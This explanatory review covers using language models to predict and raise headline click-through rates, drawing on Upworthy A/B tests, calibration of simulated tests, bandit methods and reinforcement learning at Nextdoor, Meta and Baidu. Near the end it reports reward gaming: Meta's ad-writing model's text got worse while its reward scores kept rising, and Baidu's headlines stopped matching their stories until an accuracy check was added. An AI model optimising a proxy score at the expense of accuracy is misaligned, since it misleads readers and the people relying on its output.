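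| Feature | Opus 5.5 | Expected with random mistakes | Weakened classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | −0.072 | −0.077 | −0.144 |
| Digits | +0.121 | +0.049 | +0.112 |
| Length in words | +0.171 | +0.052 | +0.134 |
| First person | +0.064 | +0.048 | +0.102 |
| Negation | +0.002 | +0.015 | +0.056 |

Opus's question-mark correlation is half that of the weakened classifier, and the gap of 0.072 has a 95% interval from 0.034 to 0.112. Opus seems to lack the information that question headlines lost about twice as often as they won with this audience. A predictor with that information would favor the headline without a question whenever the other evidence was inconclusive. Opus was nearly as accurate as the classifier without doing this, presumably because it detected other qualities that the classifier missed.

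Across seven features and two prompted models, only 4 of 14 comparisons were significant after correction for multiple testing. Three were for Qwen (question mark, negation and length) and one was for Opus (question mark). Two more, Qwen on digits and Opus on negation, were so close to the threshold that the test's random resampling could have determined whether they were significant, so Jung and An advise reading the result as four to six significant comparisons. They designed the test after seeing the correlations, so it is exploratory.

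The models may also misjudge features in the ten other comparisons, since the test could easily miss a modest error. But this analysis gives little support to a general claim that prompted models misread headlines. The strongest findings are Qwen's errors on question marks and negation, which Jung and An also found with two other methods of analysis. Negation, however, may not affect clicks at all, because the interval for its actual correlation includes zero (−0.002 to 0.070).

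Every model in the first table, including the click-trained one, favored longer headlines more than readers did. A model could do this even if it estimated the effect of length correctly. If longer headlines win 55% of otherwise equal pairs, a model will be right most often if it always picks the longer one, which exaggerates the pattern. Training on clicks doesn't remove this kind of exaggeration.

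### Other models and other wording

Other prompted models also misjudge question marks. Jung and An ran the same analysis on answers from Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and the chat version of Qwen3-8B, which were asked which headline would get the higher CTR and, separately, which they would choose themselves. In those 2,292 pairs, the question-mark correlation was −0.185 for readers' actual clicks and between −0.061 and +0.061 for all six combinations of model and question, so none came close to the readers' aversion. Four of the six differed significantly from the weakened classifier. When forecasting CTR, Sonnet also favored longer headlines about twice as strongly as readers did, with a correlation of +0.222 against +0.112.

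Changing the question to which headline got the higher CTR made Qwen3-8B-Base somewhat more accurate overall, at 57.0%, but didn't remove its question-mark error. Its question-mark correlation rose from +0.075 to +0.101. The negation error did disappear, with that correlation going from −0.054 to +0.030, close to the actual +0.035. The prompt can therefore account for part of what looks like misjudgment, but part remains even when the question is directly about CTR.

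Training on clicks corrected the question-mark error. The click-trained model's correlation of −0.165 is well inside the interval for the actual correlation, −0.208 to −0.140. The base model and the reader question were unchanged, so neither the model's size nor the question's wording can have caused the original error.

### Does the error come from what people say they like?

Jung and An interpret the question-mark error using economists' distinction between stated preferences, which people express when asked, and revealed preferences, which show in their choices. In their view, a prompted model's answers reflect stated preferences, while clicks reflect revealed ones.

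This would explain the error only if people said they liked question headlines but avoided clicking them. Jung and An did not survey anyone, so this is untested.

The few existing surveys point the other way. *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows* describes an experiment by Joshua Scacco and Ashley Muddiman of the Engaging News Project at the University of Texas. They showed 2,057 US adults political headlines in several styles, including "How 'kooky' is Trump's Keystone Pipeline proposal?" People reacted more negatively to the questions than to traditional headlines and expected to engage less with the stories. In another experiment, which researchers described on the website of the US public broadcaster KQED, the question format made no apparent difference to whether people wanted to read a story.

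A model that faithfully reproduced survey answers like these would favor headlines without questions or show no preference, but Qwen favored question headlines. The comparison isn't exact, because Scacco and Muddiman used news about immigration, the economy and Congress, and Upworthy's readers might have answered differently. Still, the surveys give no reason to think that the error comes from people saying they like question headlines.

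The effect of changing the wording also fits this explanation poorly. Asking about CTR should steer a model away from personal taste and towards behavior, yet Qwen's preference for questions grew slightly. In the other three models, Jung and An found significant differences between the two wordings in 5 of 21 feature correlations. Two of those were in the chat version of Qwen, whose answers as a reader depended mostly on which headline came first.

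Professional advice is another possible source of this error. Jarrett (2013), in *Are you more likely to click headlines that are phrased as a question?*, notes that editors and marketers have recommended question headlines for decades. The web text used to train models presumably contains far more of this advice than click counts. This would explain why the error persists when the prompt asks for a forecast, since the advice is a claim about what gets clicks. It also fits Banerjee and Urminsky's finding that industry advice is not always a useful guide to the direction of an effect.

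People who write headlines may misjudge some of the same features. *Reading dies in complexity* found that readers of Upworthy and the Washington Post clicked more on simply written headlines, while a sample of journalists showed no preference for them. Nobody has directly tested whether the models' errors come from marketing advice in their training data. One way to test this would be to compare models trained with and without marketing guides.

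The stated-preference explanation would be easier to check. Jung and An suggest giving the same pairs to a sample of readers, though no survey can now reach the audience of 2013 to 2015. The two surveys by Ye and colleagues may already contain some of the data. Correlating question marks with the students' choices would show whether the students shared Qwen's preference.

### Simulated readers and softened headlines

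In *Can AI Debias the News?*, a study of political headlines, Feroz and Kunst (2026) compared models with people who answered the same questions. They tested whether small wording changes would make conservatives more receptive to a liberal outlet. They had OpenAI's o3-mini replace charged words with milder ones in ten MSNBC opinion headlines and their subheadings. In a headline about Trump and the Civil Rights Act, for example, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission".

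In the first experiment, 176 US Republicans rated all ten items, each randomly shown in its original or softened version. Feroz and Kunst then had o3-mini play 176 simulated readers. Each had the age, gender, race and attitudes of one human participant, and saw the same versions. The table gives the average change in rating from the original to the softened version, on seven-point scales:

| Rating | People | Simulated readers |
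|---|---|---|
| Shows anti-conservative bias | −0.09 | −0.44 |
| Is trustworthy | +0.05 | +0.27 |
| Tells the whole story | −0.01 | +0.25 |
| Open to considering the perspective | +0.04 | +0.29 |

The changes in simulated ratings were all statistically significant, but none of the changes in human ratings were. Five other OpenAI models, including GPT-5, produced the same pattern. A very small benefit in the human ratings is still possible (the interval for trustworthiness runs from −0.07 to +0.17), but the simulated effects were significantly larger on every rating.

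A separate group of 100 conservatives noticed the difference when they read both versions side by side, and rated the softened ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 on a 100-point scale. Participants in the main experiment saw only one version of each item, as readers do in an A/B test, and the milder words didn't affect their ratings. The simulated readers also saw only one version of each item, but they reacted to the word choice.

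The models also gave too much weight to a headline's wording and too little to the reader's familiarity with the topic. Human participants trusted a headline much more when they had recently seen its topic in the news. One standard deviation of extra familiarity went with a 0.87-point rise in trust. For the simulated readers, whose prompts included the same familiarity scores, the rise was only 0.03 points.

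In a second experiment, o3-mini could reframe the whole headline, and this time conservatives found the headlines more trustworthy and complete and were more willing to engage with them. The simulated readers' ratings generally shifted in the same direction, though some shifted too much. Three of the six models also predicted that liberals would react badly to the reframed headlines, which didn't happen. In all six models' simulations, the reframing worked better on people who identified strongly with their political side, but the human data showed no such pattern.

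These were ratings of trust and openness, so they don't show whether models overstate the effect of a rewrite on clicks. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* describes the opposite error for Upworthy headlines, where a model's raw answers understated the effect on click-through rate. Models can overstate or understate effects, depending on the outcome measured and the prompt.

The simulated readers mispredicted participants' ratings even with detailed profiles of those participants. The ratings are stated attitudes, which prompted models should reproduce if the stated-preference explanation is right. A prompted model's answer can therefore differ from what people say as well as from what they click.

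## When can a simulated test replace or shorten a real one?

A simulated test can be useful even if the model doesn't behave like a reader, as long as its errors follow a regular pattern that a publisher can measure on past tests and correct. For example, if a model always predicted twice the real click rate, the publisher could halve its predictions. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Joel Persson, Mårten Schultzberg and Sebastian Ankargren of Spotify set out when such a correction gives the same result as a test on people. On Upworthy data, their best correction recovered about two thirds of the human effect. A safer approach is to keep the real test but start it from the model's prediction.

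### Surrogacy and comparability

Suppose a simulated test compares two headlines. Let *W* be 1 for the headline with the feature under study, such as a question, and 0 for the other. Let *X* be known facts about the test, such as its date, *Y* the human outcome, and *S* the model's answer. *S* is a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcome of interest.

The first condition, surrogacy, is that the answer carries all the information about the feature's effect:

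*E[Y | W, X, S] = E[Y | X, S]*

Surrogacy requires that, once *X* and *S* are known, learning which headline is the question doesn't improve the forecast of clicks. If the model predicts a CTR of 0.8% for both a question and a statement, the two must have the same actual CTR on average. Surrogacy fails if questions get fewer clicks than statements with the same prediction.

The second condition, comparability, is that the link between answers and clicks is the same in the new setting. With *P* = 0 for past tests on people and *P* = 1 for the simulated test,

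*E[Y | X, S, P = 0] = E[Y | X, S, P = 1]*

The past tests must also include headlines with similar values of *X* and *S*. A new audience can make the past tests no longer comparable, and so can a new model or prompt, because either one changes what the answers mean.

If both conditions hold, calibration gives the correct average effect. A program learns from the past tests what click rate usually goes with each answer:

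*μ(x, s) = E[Y | X = x, S = s, P = 0]*

It then applies this calibration function to every answer in the simulated test and subtracts one group's average from the other's:

*effect = E[μ(X, S) | W = 1] − E[μ(X, S) | W = 0]*

Calibration can fix answers that are all too high, too low or too close together, but not an error that affects only one kind of headline. For example, the prompted Qwen model favored question headlines, which readers avoided. A calibration function that turns higher answers into higher predicted click rates would preserve that error.

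Persson and colleagues expect surrogacy to be most plausible when a model is trained on data from past experiments in which the versions are labeled. Training on ordinary records of user behavior may teach a model how people act without teaching it how they respond to a change.

### Why average several answers?

A model's answer usually varies when a researcher repeats the question. Each answer is then the model's long-run average, *θ*, plus random noise with variance *σ²*. Noise hides part of the link between answers and clicks, so the calibration function comes out too flat. In a simple linear case, the estimated effect shrinks to a fraction *R* of the true one:

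*R = Var(θ | X) / (Var(θ | X) + σ² / K)*

*K* is the number of answers averaged for each headline. If the noise in a single answer has the same variance as *θ*, one answer gives *R* = 0.50 and ten give 0.91. In a simulation with deliberately heavy noise and a true effect of 0.30, Persson and colleagues estimated an average effect of 0.02 from single answers and 0.28 from 200. Averaging more answers doesn't correct errors in *θ* itself.

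### Question headlines at Upworthy

Persson and colleagues applied the method to 417 Upworthy tests in which one of the two headlines was a question and the other wasn't. GPT-4o mini predicted each headline's CTR ten times, and they averaged the answers. They fitted the calibration function on other tests from the archive, using either a linear formula or one of two methods that can follow curves by combining many decision trees:

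| Estimate | Effect of a question on CTR | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human clicks | −0.00116 | 100% |
| Model's raw answers | −0.00045 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.00056 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.00079 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.00072 | 62% |

The human effect is a drop in click rate of about 0.12 percentage points, or three to four clicks in 3,100 impressions. The raw answers also showed a drop, but it was significantly too small, as was the effect after linear calibration.

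According to the abstract, nonparametric calibration (the two tree methods) "closes the gap". Their estimates still fall short of the human effect by about a third. This shortfall is within sampling error (*t* = 1.2 and 1.4), but the sampling error is large. For the random forest, a 95% interval for the shortfall runs from slightly below zero to about 0.001, which would be most of the effect. The boosted trees gave about −0.0010 with five answers per headline and −0.00072 with ten. More answers should have brought the estimate closer to the human effect, so much of these differences is probably noise.

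It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the model's answers, because the calibration function used headline length as well. Longer headlines tended to win at Upworthy, so if the question headlines were shorter than their rivals, length alone could have produced part of the calibrated effect. The published comparison does not include a calibration without length.

Comparability was also easy here, because the calibration data came from the same site and years and included clicks on other question headlines. A publisher trying a new style of headline would have no earlier clicks on that style to calibrate with.

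### What can past tests verify?

Past tests can show that a calibration function is wrong, because the errors of a working one should average zero on tests it hasn't seen. Persson and colleagues fitted linear and tree-based versions on the earliest 333 question tests and checked them on the latest 84. The linear version missed the average click-through rate by 0.20 percentage points, nearly four standard errors. The two tree-based versions missed by 0.08 and 0.07 points, which could be chance.

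Passing this check is weak evidence because it concerns the average click rate, while the effect is the difference between two headlines' click rates. It also provides no evidence about a change that past tests never included.

They also calculated how far the estimate could be off if the new headlines differ from the old ones:

*largest error ≤ 2B (TV₀ + TV₁)*

*B* is the largest possible outcome, here 1. *TV₀* and *TV₁* measure how much the old and new data differ for statements and for questions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Between the early and late tests they were 0.828 and 0.821, so the bound is 3.30. This bound rules out no possible difference between two effects, because a click rate lies between 0 and 1, so effects on it lie between −1 and 1 and can differ by at most 2.

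The problem is mostly that the formula allows for unrealistically high click rates. If no headline's expected CTR can exceed 5%, a tighter version of the same argument gives 0.05 × 1.65, or about 0.08, which is still some 70 times the effect of a question. The actual error in this check was at most 0.00013, partly because much of the change over time shifted click rates equally for both kinds of headline. Nobody could have known that in advance without human data, which is why Persson and colleagues call simulated tests "correct only by assumption".

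### From average effects to single tests

Even a perfect estimate of the average effect would not tell an editor which of two headlines to use. Questions lose on average, but about a third of them beat their rivals. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, asks whether a change in a model's score predicts the change in human behavior from one test to the next. The paper calls this trial-level surrogacy and measures it by a squared correlation. If *d* is the true difference in score between two versions and *c* the true difference in CTR, then

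*R² = Cov(d, c)² / (Var(d) · Var(c))*

Noise in the scores and the click rates makes the observed correlation too small. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling variance of each from its observed variance.

For the Upworthy archive, Schultzberg took one pair of headlines from each of 183 tests, all from outside the period of faulty randomization. GPT-4o mini rated each headline five times on a scale from 0 to 100. Noise in the ratings and click rates should have reduced the squared correlation by only about a third. Even after correction for this noise, *R²* was 0.023. If the differences in rating and click rate within pairs follow normal distributions centered on zero, a model with that correlation would rate the better headline higher in about 55% of pairs.

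The correlation then determines which changes a company can make without a test. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company adopts a change if the risk that it does no good is at most 10%, discards it if the risk that it would have helped is at most 10%, and tests it otherwise. On the Upworthy data, a new headline would have had to score 134 points higher than the old one to be adopted without a test. The scale has 100 points, so all 183 changes needed an A/B test.

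This is poor evidence against predicting clicks with a model, because the prompt was about how clearly the headline told readers what they would get, without withholding the point, and not about clicks. Upworthy often did well by withholding the point. A model trained on clicks would surely have a higher correlation, but nobody has run this analysis on one.

A better predictor would still leave many tests to run. Schultzberg calculated how often the rule would decide by itself in an invented example, a customer-support assistant. The second column below is a further calculation from the same settings:

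| *R²* | Score is right about the direction | Adopt without a test | Discard without a test | Run the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 67% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 13.7% | 5.8% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 83% | 27.3% | 16.0% | 57% |

Even a score that is right 83% of the time can settle at most half of the cases at a 10% risk. A publisher that accepted a higher risk could skip more tests, and the wrong headline on one story does much less harm than a bad change to a whole product.

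Skipping tests also removes the data that would show whether the score still works. Schultzberg therefore proposes testing a random share of the changes that the rule would adopt. In a simulation where high scores stopped leading to better outcomes, 31% of the adopted changes did no good, against a promised maximum of 10%. Testing 40% of the adopted changes caught the problem in 96% of runs, compared with 1.7% for monitoring only the ordinary tests.

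### Predicting only when the model is confident

A model could also decide the clear cases and leave the rest to a real test. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, tried this on web pages for Squoosh, a company that sells such predictions. Given screenshots from 330 past A/B tests, Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked a winner 16 to 20 times for each test.

In these tests the new version usually won, so a model could score well by always choosing it. Dooskin therefore used Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

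*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

On tests with a significant winner, the model's kappa was 0.108, where 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect agreement, and the interval included zero. When the model answered only if one version led by at least 60% of the votes, it answered about half the tests and its kappa rose to 0.311 (interval 0.025 to 0.555). But that was the best result from four thresholds tried on those tests.

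The result didn't repeat on 109 new tests, where Dooskin required a unanimous vote. The model answered 33 and got 25 right, while always choosing the new version would have got 31 right. The model's kappa was −0.100. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and predicting the results of web page tests is a different task from predicting those of headline tests.

Unanimity was also a poor sign of accuracy. Asking the model again mostly produced the same answer, as it did in all 31 unanimous cases that an earlier run had also judged. For headlines, Haiku was somewhat more accurate when changing their order didn't change its answer, so consistency may be a slightly useful sign of accuracy there.

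### How large should a human pilot be?

Between a pure simulation and a full A/B test lies a pilot, a small test on real readers. Persson and colleagues treat its size as a trade-off between the cost of the pilot and the cost of a wrong choice:

*L(n) = n·c + N·ℓ·Pr(|estimate − true effect| > k)*

*n* is the number of people in the pilot, and *c* is the cost of including each one. *N* is the number who will see the chosen version, *ℓ* is the loss per person from a wrong choice, and *k* is the smallest error that matters. The best pilot size is the *n* that minimizes *L*. A pilot is worth more when a wrong choice would cause a large loss, the new data differ from the calibration data, or the change is of a new kind.

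The estimate in this formula combines the pilot with the simulation, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. This can mislead when the simulated result is precise but biased. In the Upworthy example, the standard error was 0.00013 for the linear calibration and 0.00024 for the human data. Weighting by precision would put 77% of the weight on the simulation and give an estimated effect of −0.00070, whereas 417 real tests found −0.00116. Persson and colleagues also suggest using the pilot to measure the simulation's error and subtract it, which avoids this problem.

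A small pilot of a single headline pair provides little information. If the true click-through rates were 1.2% and 1.0%, the better headline would be ahead after 500 impressions each only about 62% of the time, compared with 77% for a typical Upworthy test. A publisher would probably learn more by pooling small pilots from many stories to check the model's calibration.

### Predictions as imaginary impressions

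LOLA, the method in Ye and colleagues' 2025 *Marketing Science* paper, combines predictions with real reader data during the test. It treats a predicted CTR as if it came from earlier readers. A prediction of 1% with a weight of 1,000 counts as 1,000 impressions and 10 clicks. LOLA then adds real impressions to the imaginary ones, so a wrong prediction matters less as the test goes on.

LOLA builds on a bandit, an algorithm that moves traffic towards the better versions while the test is still running. Chartbeat's headline tool uses one kind. Ye and colleagues use another, the upper confidence bound, which gives each headline a score before every impression:

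*U₁ = clicks / n + α √(log t / n)*

The first term is the headline's click rate so far, *n* is its number of impressions and *t* is the number of impressions for the whole test. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the headline gets more impressions. The algorithm shows the headline with the highest score, which favors headlines with a high click rate or few impressions.

LOLA calculates a second score that includes the prediction *p* with weight *m*:

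*U₂ = (clicks + p·m) / (n + m) + α √(log t / (n + m))*

It takes the lower of the two scores for each headline and shows the headline whose lower score is highest. It then records whether the reader clicked and repeats the calculation for the next reader. The prediction comes from the fine-tuned Llama model and doesn't change during the test.

Early in a test, *U₁* has a very large bonus and *U₂* is usually lower, so the predictions largely determine which headline LOLA shows. Later, *U₁* limits the effect of a prediction that was too high. Suppose a headline has a predicted click rate of 2% but gets 5 clicks in 1,000 impressions, in a test with 4,000 impressions in total. With Ye and colleagues' values of *m* = 1,000 and *α* = 0.08, *U₂* is 1.8% and *U₁* is 1.2%. LOLA uses the lower value, so it abandons the headline sooner than it would with *U₂* alone.

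They chose the weight by trying several values on tests used for neither training nor evaluation. At zero, LOLA is an ordinary bandit, and at infinity it always shows the headline with the highest prediction. The best value was 1,000, which suggests that the prediction was worth roughly a third of a typical Upworthy test, though 1,800 did almost as well.

### How much does LOLA gain?

Ye and colleagues compared four methods over different amounts of traffic. The A/B test in the comparison spends the first 20% of impressions on testing and shows the winner to everyone else. The table gives the difference in total clicks:

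| Impressions per headline | LOLA vs. A/B test | LOLA vs. standard bandit | LOLA vs. prediction alone | Prediction alone vs. A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +8.7% | +7.0% | +0.1% | +8.6% |
| 200 | +8.2% | +5.0% | +1.8% | +6.3% |
| 400 | +5.8% | +4.0% | +3.0% | +2.7% |
| 1,000 | +5.1% | +2.2% | +5.0% | +0.1% |

With very little traffic, LOLA's gain comes entirely from the prediction. At 50 impressions per headline, LOLA and the prediction alone did equally well. The A/B test shows each headline to only ten readers, most likely without a single click, and then picks a winner almost at random. LOLA's 7% lead over the standard bandit is also small in absolute terms, at about 2.7 clicks per story instead of 2.5.

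Real clicks become more informative as traffic grows. The standard bandit matched the prediction at around 600 impressions per headline and was clearly better by 800. The A/B test matched the prediction at 1,000. For a site with fewer impressions per headline than that, publishing the headline with the highest prediction would have been at least as good as running an A/B test, provided the site had a predictor trained on an audience like its own.

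Larger sites would gain less from LOLA, because its lead over the standard bandit would disappear with unlimited traffic. The lead was already shrinking in the longest of these simulations, which gave each headline 1,000 impressions in total, about a third of what Upworthy used for testing alone.

The predictions also did little to shorten tests. In another version, Ye and colleagues stopped a test once the algorithm identified a good set of headlines, meaning ones with CTRs within half a percentage point of the best. This version used 1.47% fewer impressions than an A/B test and succeeded 2.4 percentage points more often. Half a point is a wide margin, since a typical headline's CTR was about 1%.

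### Replays and live trials

All these gains come from simulations based on old data, not from live tests in which LOLA chose headlines for readers. Ye and colleagues treated each headline's recorded CTR as its true rate and had a program generate random clicks at that rate.

The replay makes the task easier in several ways. Recorded rates are partly due to chance, which exaggerates the differences between headlines and therefore the benefit of finding the best one. The replay also keeps each headline's rate constant. In a live test, a bandit shows different headlines at different times, so a change in the audience could look like a difference in appeal, as may have happened during the archive's randomization fault. Finally, the replay used the set of tests on which the predictor had looked unusually accurate, so LOLA might gain less on other tests.

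*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (2026) describes a headline system that first tests new headlines on live clicks with a bandit, then switches to a trained ranking model once they have enough impressions. LOLA uses a model first and live clicks later.

The closest live trial of LOLA's idea involved readers' comments. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, describe a test at NAVER Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform that shows comments to attract people to a series. GPT-4.1 estimated how likely each comment was to draw a click, and the bandit gave each estimate the same weight as 40 impressions. The median comment got only 12 impressions in a week, so the estimate usually outweighed the click data. The platform randomly assigned users to a bandit that used one of two kinds of estimate or a bandit that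 used none. The estimates helped most where feedback was scarce, and the gains were largest once a comment had collected a little feedback.

That comparison may overstate the model's contribution. The bandit without estimates treated every click rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, so it started each comment at an expected rate of 50%. GPT-4.1's basic estimates were mostly between 10% and 30%. Some of the gain could therefore come from starting at a more realistic rate rather than from telling good comments from bad ones. A fairer control would start every comment at the same realistic rate.

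Ye and colleagues included such a control in a replay with Thompson sampling, the kind of bandit that Lee and colleagues used. Both versions started from Upworthy's average CTR of about 1.4%, but only one also used the predictions. Their figures imply that the predictions added about 7% more clicks at 50 impressions per headline, so the gain, at least in the replay, came from distinguishing between headlines.

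## How are predicted clicks used to choose and train headlines?

Companies use predicted clicks both to choose among finished texts and to train language models that write new ones. Live tests have found modest gains: 1% more visits at the neighborhood network Nextdoor, 2.6% more clicks at the Chinese company Baidu and 6.7% more at Meta. All three used predictors trained on recorded clicks. The evidence for language models trained on the Upworthy archive to write headlines is weaker, because it comes from human evaluators rather than live readers.

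### The case for a predictor as judge

The main attraction of predicting clicks is that scoring a headline takes little computing time and no reader impressions. Jung and An report that their click-trained model can score all of their test headlines, roughly 19,000, in under half an hour on one Apple computer. Showing each of those headlines 3,100 times in a live test would take about 59 million impressions. With a predictor, a publisher could have a language model draft hundreds of headlines for a story and show readers only the most promising ones.

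A click predictor can also provide feedback for training a model to write headlines. A program can't check a headline against a correct answer, as it can with a math problem. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* that clicks can serve as the reward instead. They treat each impression as a small rating, so a text seen by thousands of people has thousands of raters rather than a few paid annotators. A newly generated text has no clicks yet, so a model trained on older texts has to estimate how well it would do.

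Jung and An suggest that a model like theirs could provide the reward for training a language model to write headlines, but they haven't tested this. They measured accuracy on headlines that Upworthy's staff wrote, and a language model may write quite different ones.

### From ranking drafts to training the writer

In the simplest use, the predictor scores every draft, and an editor reads the ranked list from the top and picks one. A predictor that can only compare two headlines at a time can narrow 25 drafts to one in 24 comparisons, by comparing each winner with the next draft. The editor can still reject a high-scoring headline that misstates the story.

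Best-of-*n* sampling, or rejection sampling, leaves out the editor. A language model writes *n* drafts for the same story, a reward model scores them, and the system publishes the one with the highest score. The writer itself doesn't change. A simple model shows how much this can help. If the drafts' true appeal and their scores follow normal distributions, the average gain over a randomly chosen draft is

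*gain = ρ · σ · mₙ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of true appeal among the drafts, *ρ* is the correlation between score and appeal, and *mₙ* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. *mₙ* is 0.56 for two drafts, 1.16 for five and 2.25 for fifty, so going from five drafts to fifty less than doubles the gain. A predictor that is right on 67% of random pairs has a *ρ* of about 0.5 and achieves half the gain of a perfect one. The formula assumes that the predictor is as reliable on the drafts it scores highest as on the others, which may not be true.

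Reinforcement learning changes the writer. The model produces a text and receives a score for it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Jiang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which begins with training a reward model *r* on pairs of texts with known click rates. For a given input *x*, the reward model's probability that text *y₁* beats text *y₂* is

*P(y₁ beats y₂) = sigmoid(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))*

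The language model *π* then writes new texts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

*average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π‖π₀)*

where *π₀* is the language model before this training. The KL term is the same measure of difference used in share matching. It penalizes the writer for moving away from its original way of writing, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. *Beyond Quality* (2025), a study of ad headlines, uses the same objective but gives one combined reward to a whole set of headlines.

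Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the writer on pairs without a separate reward model. For a pair with winner *w* and loser *l*, it minimizes

*−log sigmoid(β · [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])*

Each ratio is a headline's current probability divided by its probability before training. In the water-supply test, *w* could be the Yoko Ono headline and *l* the plain one. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the Yoko Ono headline and halves that of the plain one, the loss falls to 0.63 with *β* at 0.1. The pairs can be based on real clicks from A/B tests or on a model's ratings.

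### Email subject lines at Nextdoor

Nextdoor sends its users emails that each feature one post by a neighbor. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempt to write better subject lines with ChatGPT. The first results were poor. For a post that began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", ChatGPT wrote "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!" This was more informative but sounded like marketing, and its click rate was 56% of the original's.

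Zeng and colleagues then told ChatGPT to copy the most interesting phrase from the post without changing a word. These subject lines did better, but the post's opening words still won on average. They kept both subject lines as candidates and trained a reward model to choose between them for each post.

The training data came from live experiments in which some users got a post's opening words and others got a line ChatGPT wrote for the same post. Zeng and colleagues dropped posts with fewer than 300 sends and posts whose two click rates were within 10% of each other. This left about 50,000 examples, and ChatGPT's line had won in 40% of them. Many of these labels must be wrong. If 300 people received each line and 5% clicked, each line would get 15 clicks, and two extra clicks would make one the winner.

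Researchers fine-tuned the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer whether a subject line was excellent for its post, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Each test pair contained the post's opening words and a line written by ChatGPT. The fine-tuned model picked the winner in 66.85% of pairs, only about seven points better than always choosing the opening words, which would have been right about 60% of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they only prompted, picked the winner in 42.5% of pairs, close to the 40% it would have got by always choosing ChatGPT's line.

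The reward model mostly kept the opening words. It chose ChatGPT's line in only 37% of the pairs where that line had won, but when it chose ChatGPT's line, it was right 67% of the time. These figures imply it chose ChatGPT's line in about 22% of all pairs. In one such case, the post opened with "Good morning neighbors." and ChatGPT had extracted "My boyfriend decided to leave me took the only car".

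In production, the system scored both lines once per post, rejected the lower-scoring one and stored the winner. Nextdoor sent each post about 600 times on average, so storing the result cut the cost to 1/600 of what it would have been. Live tests compared several versions with the opening words alone:

| Subject lines | Change in sessions (visits to Nextdoor) |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, without the extraction instruction | −6.5% |
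| ChatGPT, told to extract a phrase | −2.8% |
| Extracted phrase or opening words, chosen by the reward model | +1% |

The version with the reward model also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error. If the result holds, the reward model must have picked suitable posts for ChatGPT's lines, because a random mixture of the two methods should have scored between −2.8% and zero. This is good evidence for a click-trained reward, because Nextdoor measured success by what people did, not by the reward model's own scores.

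Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write several subject lines for each post and kept the one their reward model scored highest. With two drafts, the average score was 1.18 times that of a single draft, and with five it was 1.42 times. In a live test, however, they found no promising further gain in engagement. They suggest that noise may have hidden a benefit, because this test didn't share stored subject lines between groups. Another possible explanation is that the reward model had never learned from readers' choices between two ChatGPT lines, since every training pair contrasted a post's opening words with a ChatGPT line.

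Nextdoor also fine-tuned a small GPT-3 model to write the subject lines that users had preferred. The reward model scored the fine-tuned model's subject lines at least as high as the opening words in 84% of cases, compared with 45% for ChatGPT's. However, in 72% of those cases the fine-tuned model's subject line was identical to the opening words, so it had mostly learned to copy them. Its average score was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's, and Nextdoor kept using ChatGPT to write the subject lines.

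To detect changes in users' taste, the company kept one group who received only opening words and another who received only ChatGPT's lines. Every day it compared the reward model's predictions with both groups' clicks, and it retrained the model if accuracy fell by more than 10%.

### Reinforcement learning at Meta and Baidu

Meta gives advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model for it on about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in their text, each with at least 2,000 impressions. The reward model was right on only about 57% of new pairs. They used it to train AdLlama, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and added a penalty for length because AdLlama tended to write too much. They also had to choose carefully when to stop training, because the text eventually got worse while its scores from the reward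 model kept rising.

For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model that had only learned to imitate example ads. The advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%). The 95% interval for that increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small.

Better wording may not explain all the gain. Advertisers could choose, edit or ignore the suggestions, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their ads. Meta's delivery system favors versions that perform well, so the ads may have done better partly because the system had more versions to choose from. Still, the result suggests that a reward model can be useful even if it is often wrong about individual pairs. Training averages its scores over many texts, so a weak preference for better wording can add up, as long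 as its errors aren't all biased the same way.

*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* describes a similar system for headlines in Baidu's content feed, which has about 100 million daily users. Its reward model learned from 8 million pairs of headlines with clearly different click rates. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a set of different headlines in one pass. During training, a program samples several such sets for the same input and compares each set's reward *R* with the others':

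*A = (R − mean of R) / standard deviation of R*

Training makes sets with a positive *A* more likely and sets with a negative *A* less likely. The reward combines predicted clicks with bonuses for accuracy, novelty and variety. The accuracy check is needed because without it, the predicted click rate rose while the headlines stopped matching their stories.

Baidu then used live clicks to choose among the generated headlines. The table compares each version with the original headline:

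| Writer | Selection | Change in CTR | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful headlines | None | −1.50% | – |
| Imitation of successful headlines | Bandit | +1.37% | +0.33% |
| Reinforcement learning | Bandit | +2.28% | +0.60% |
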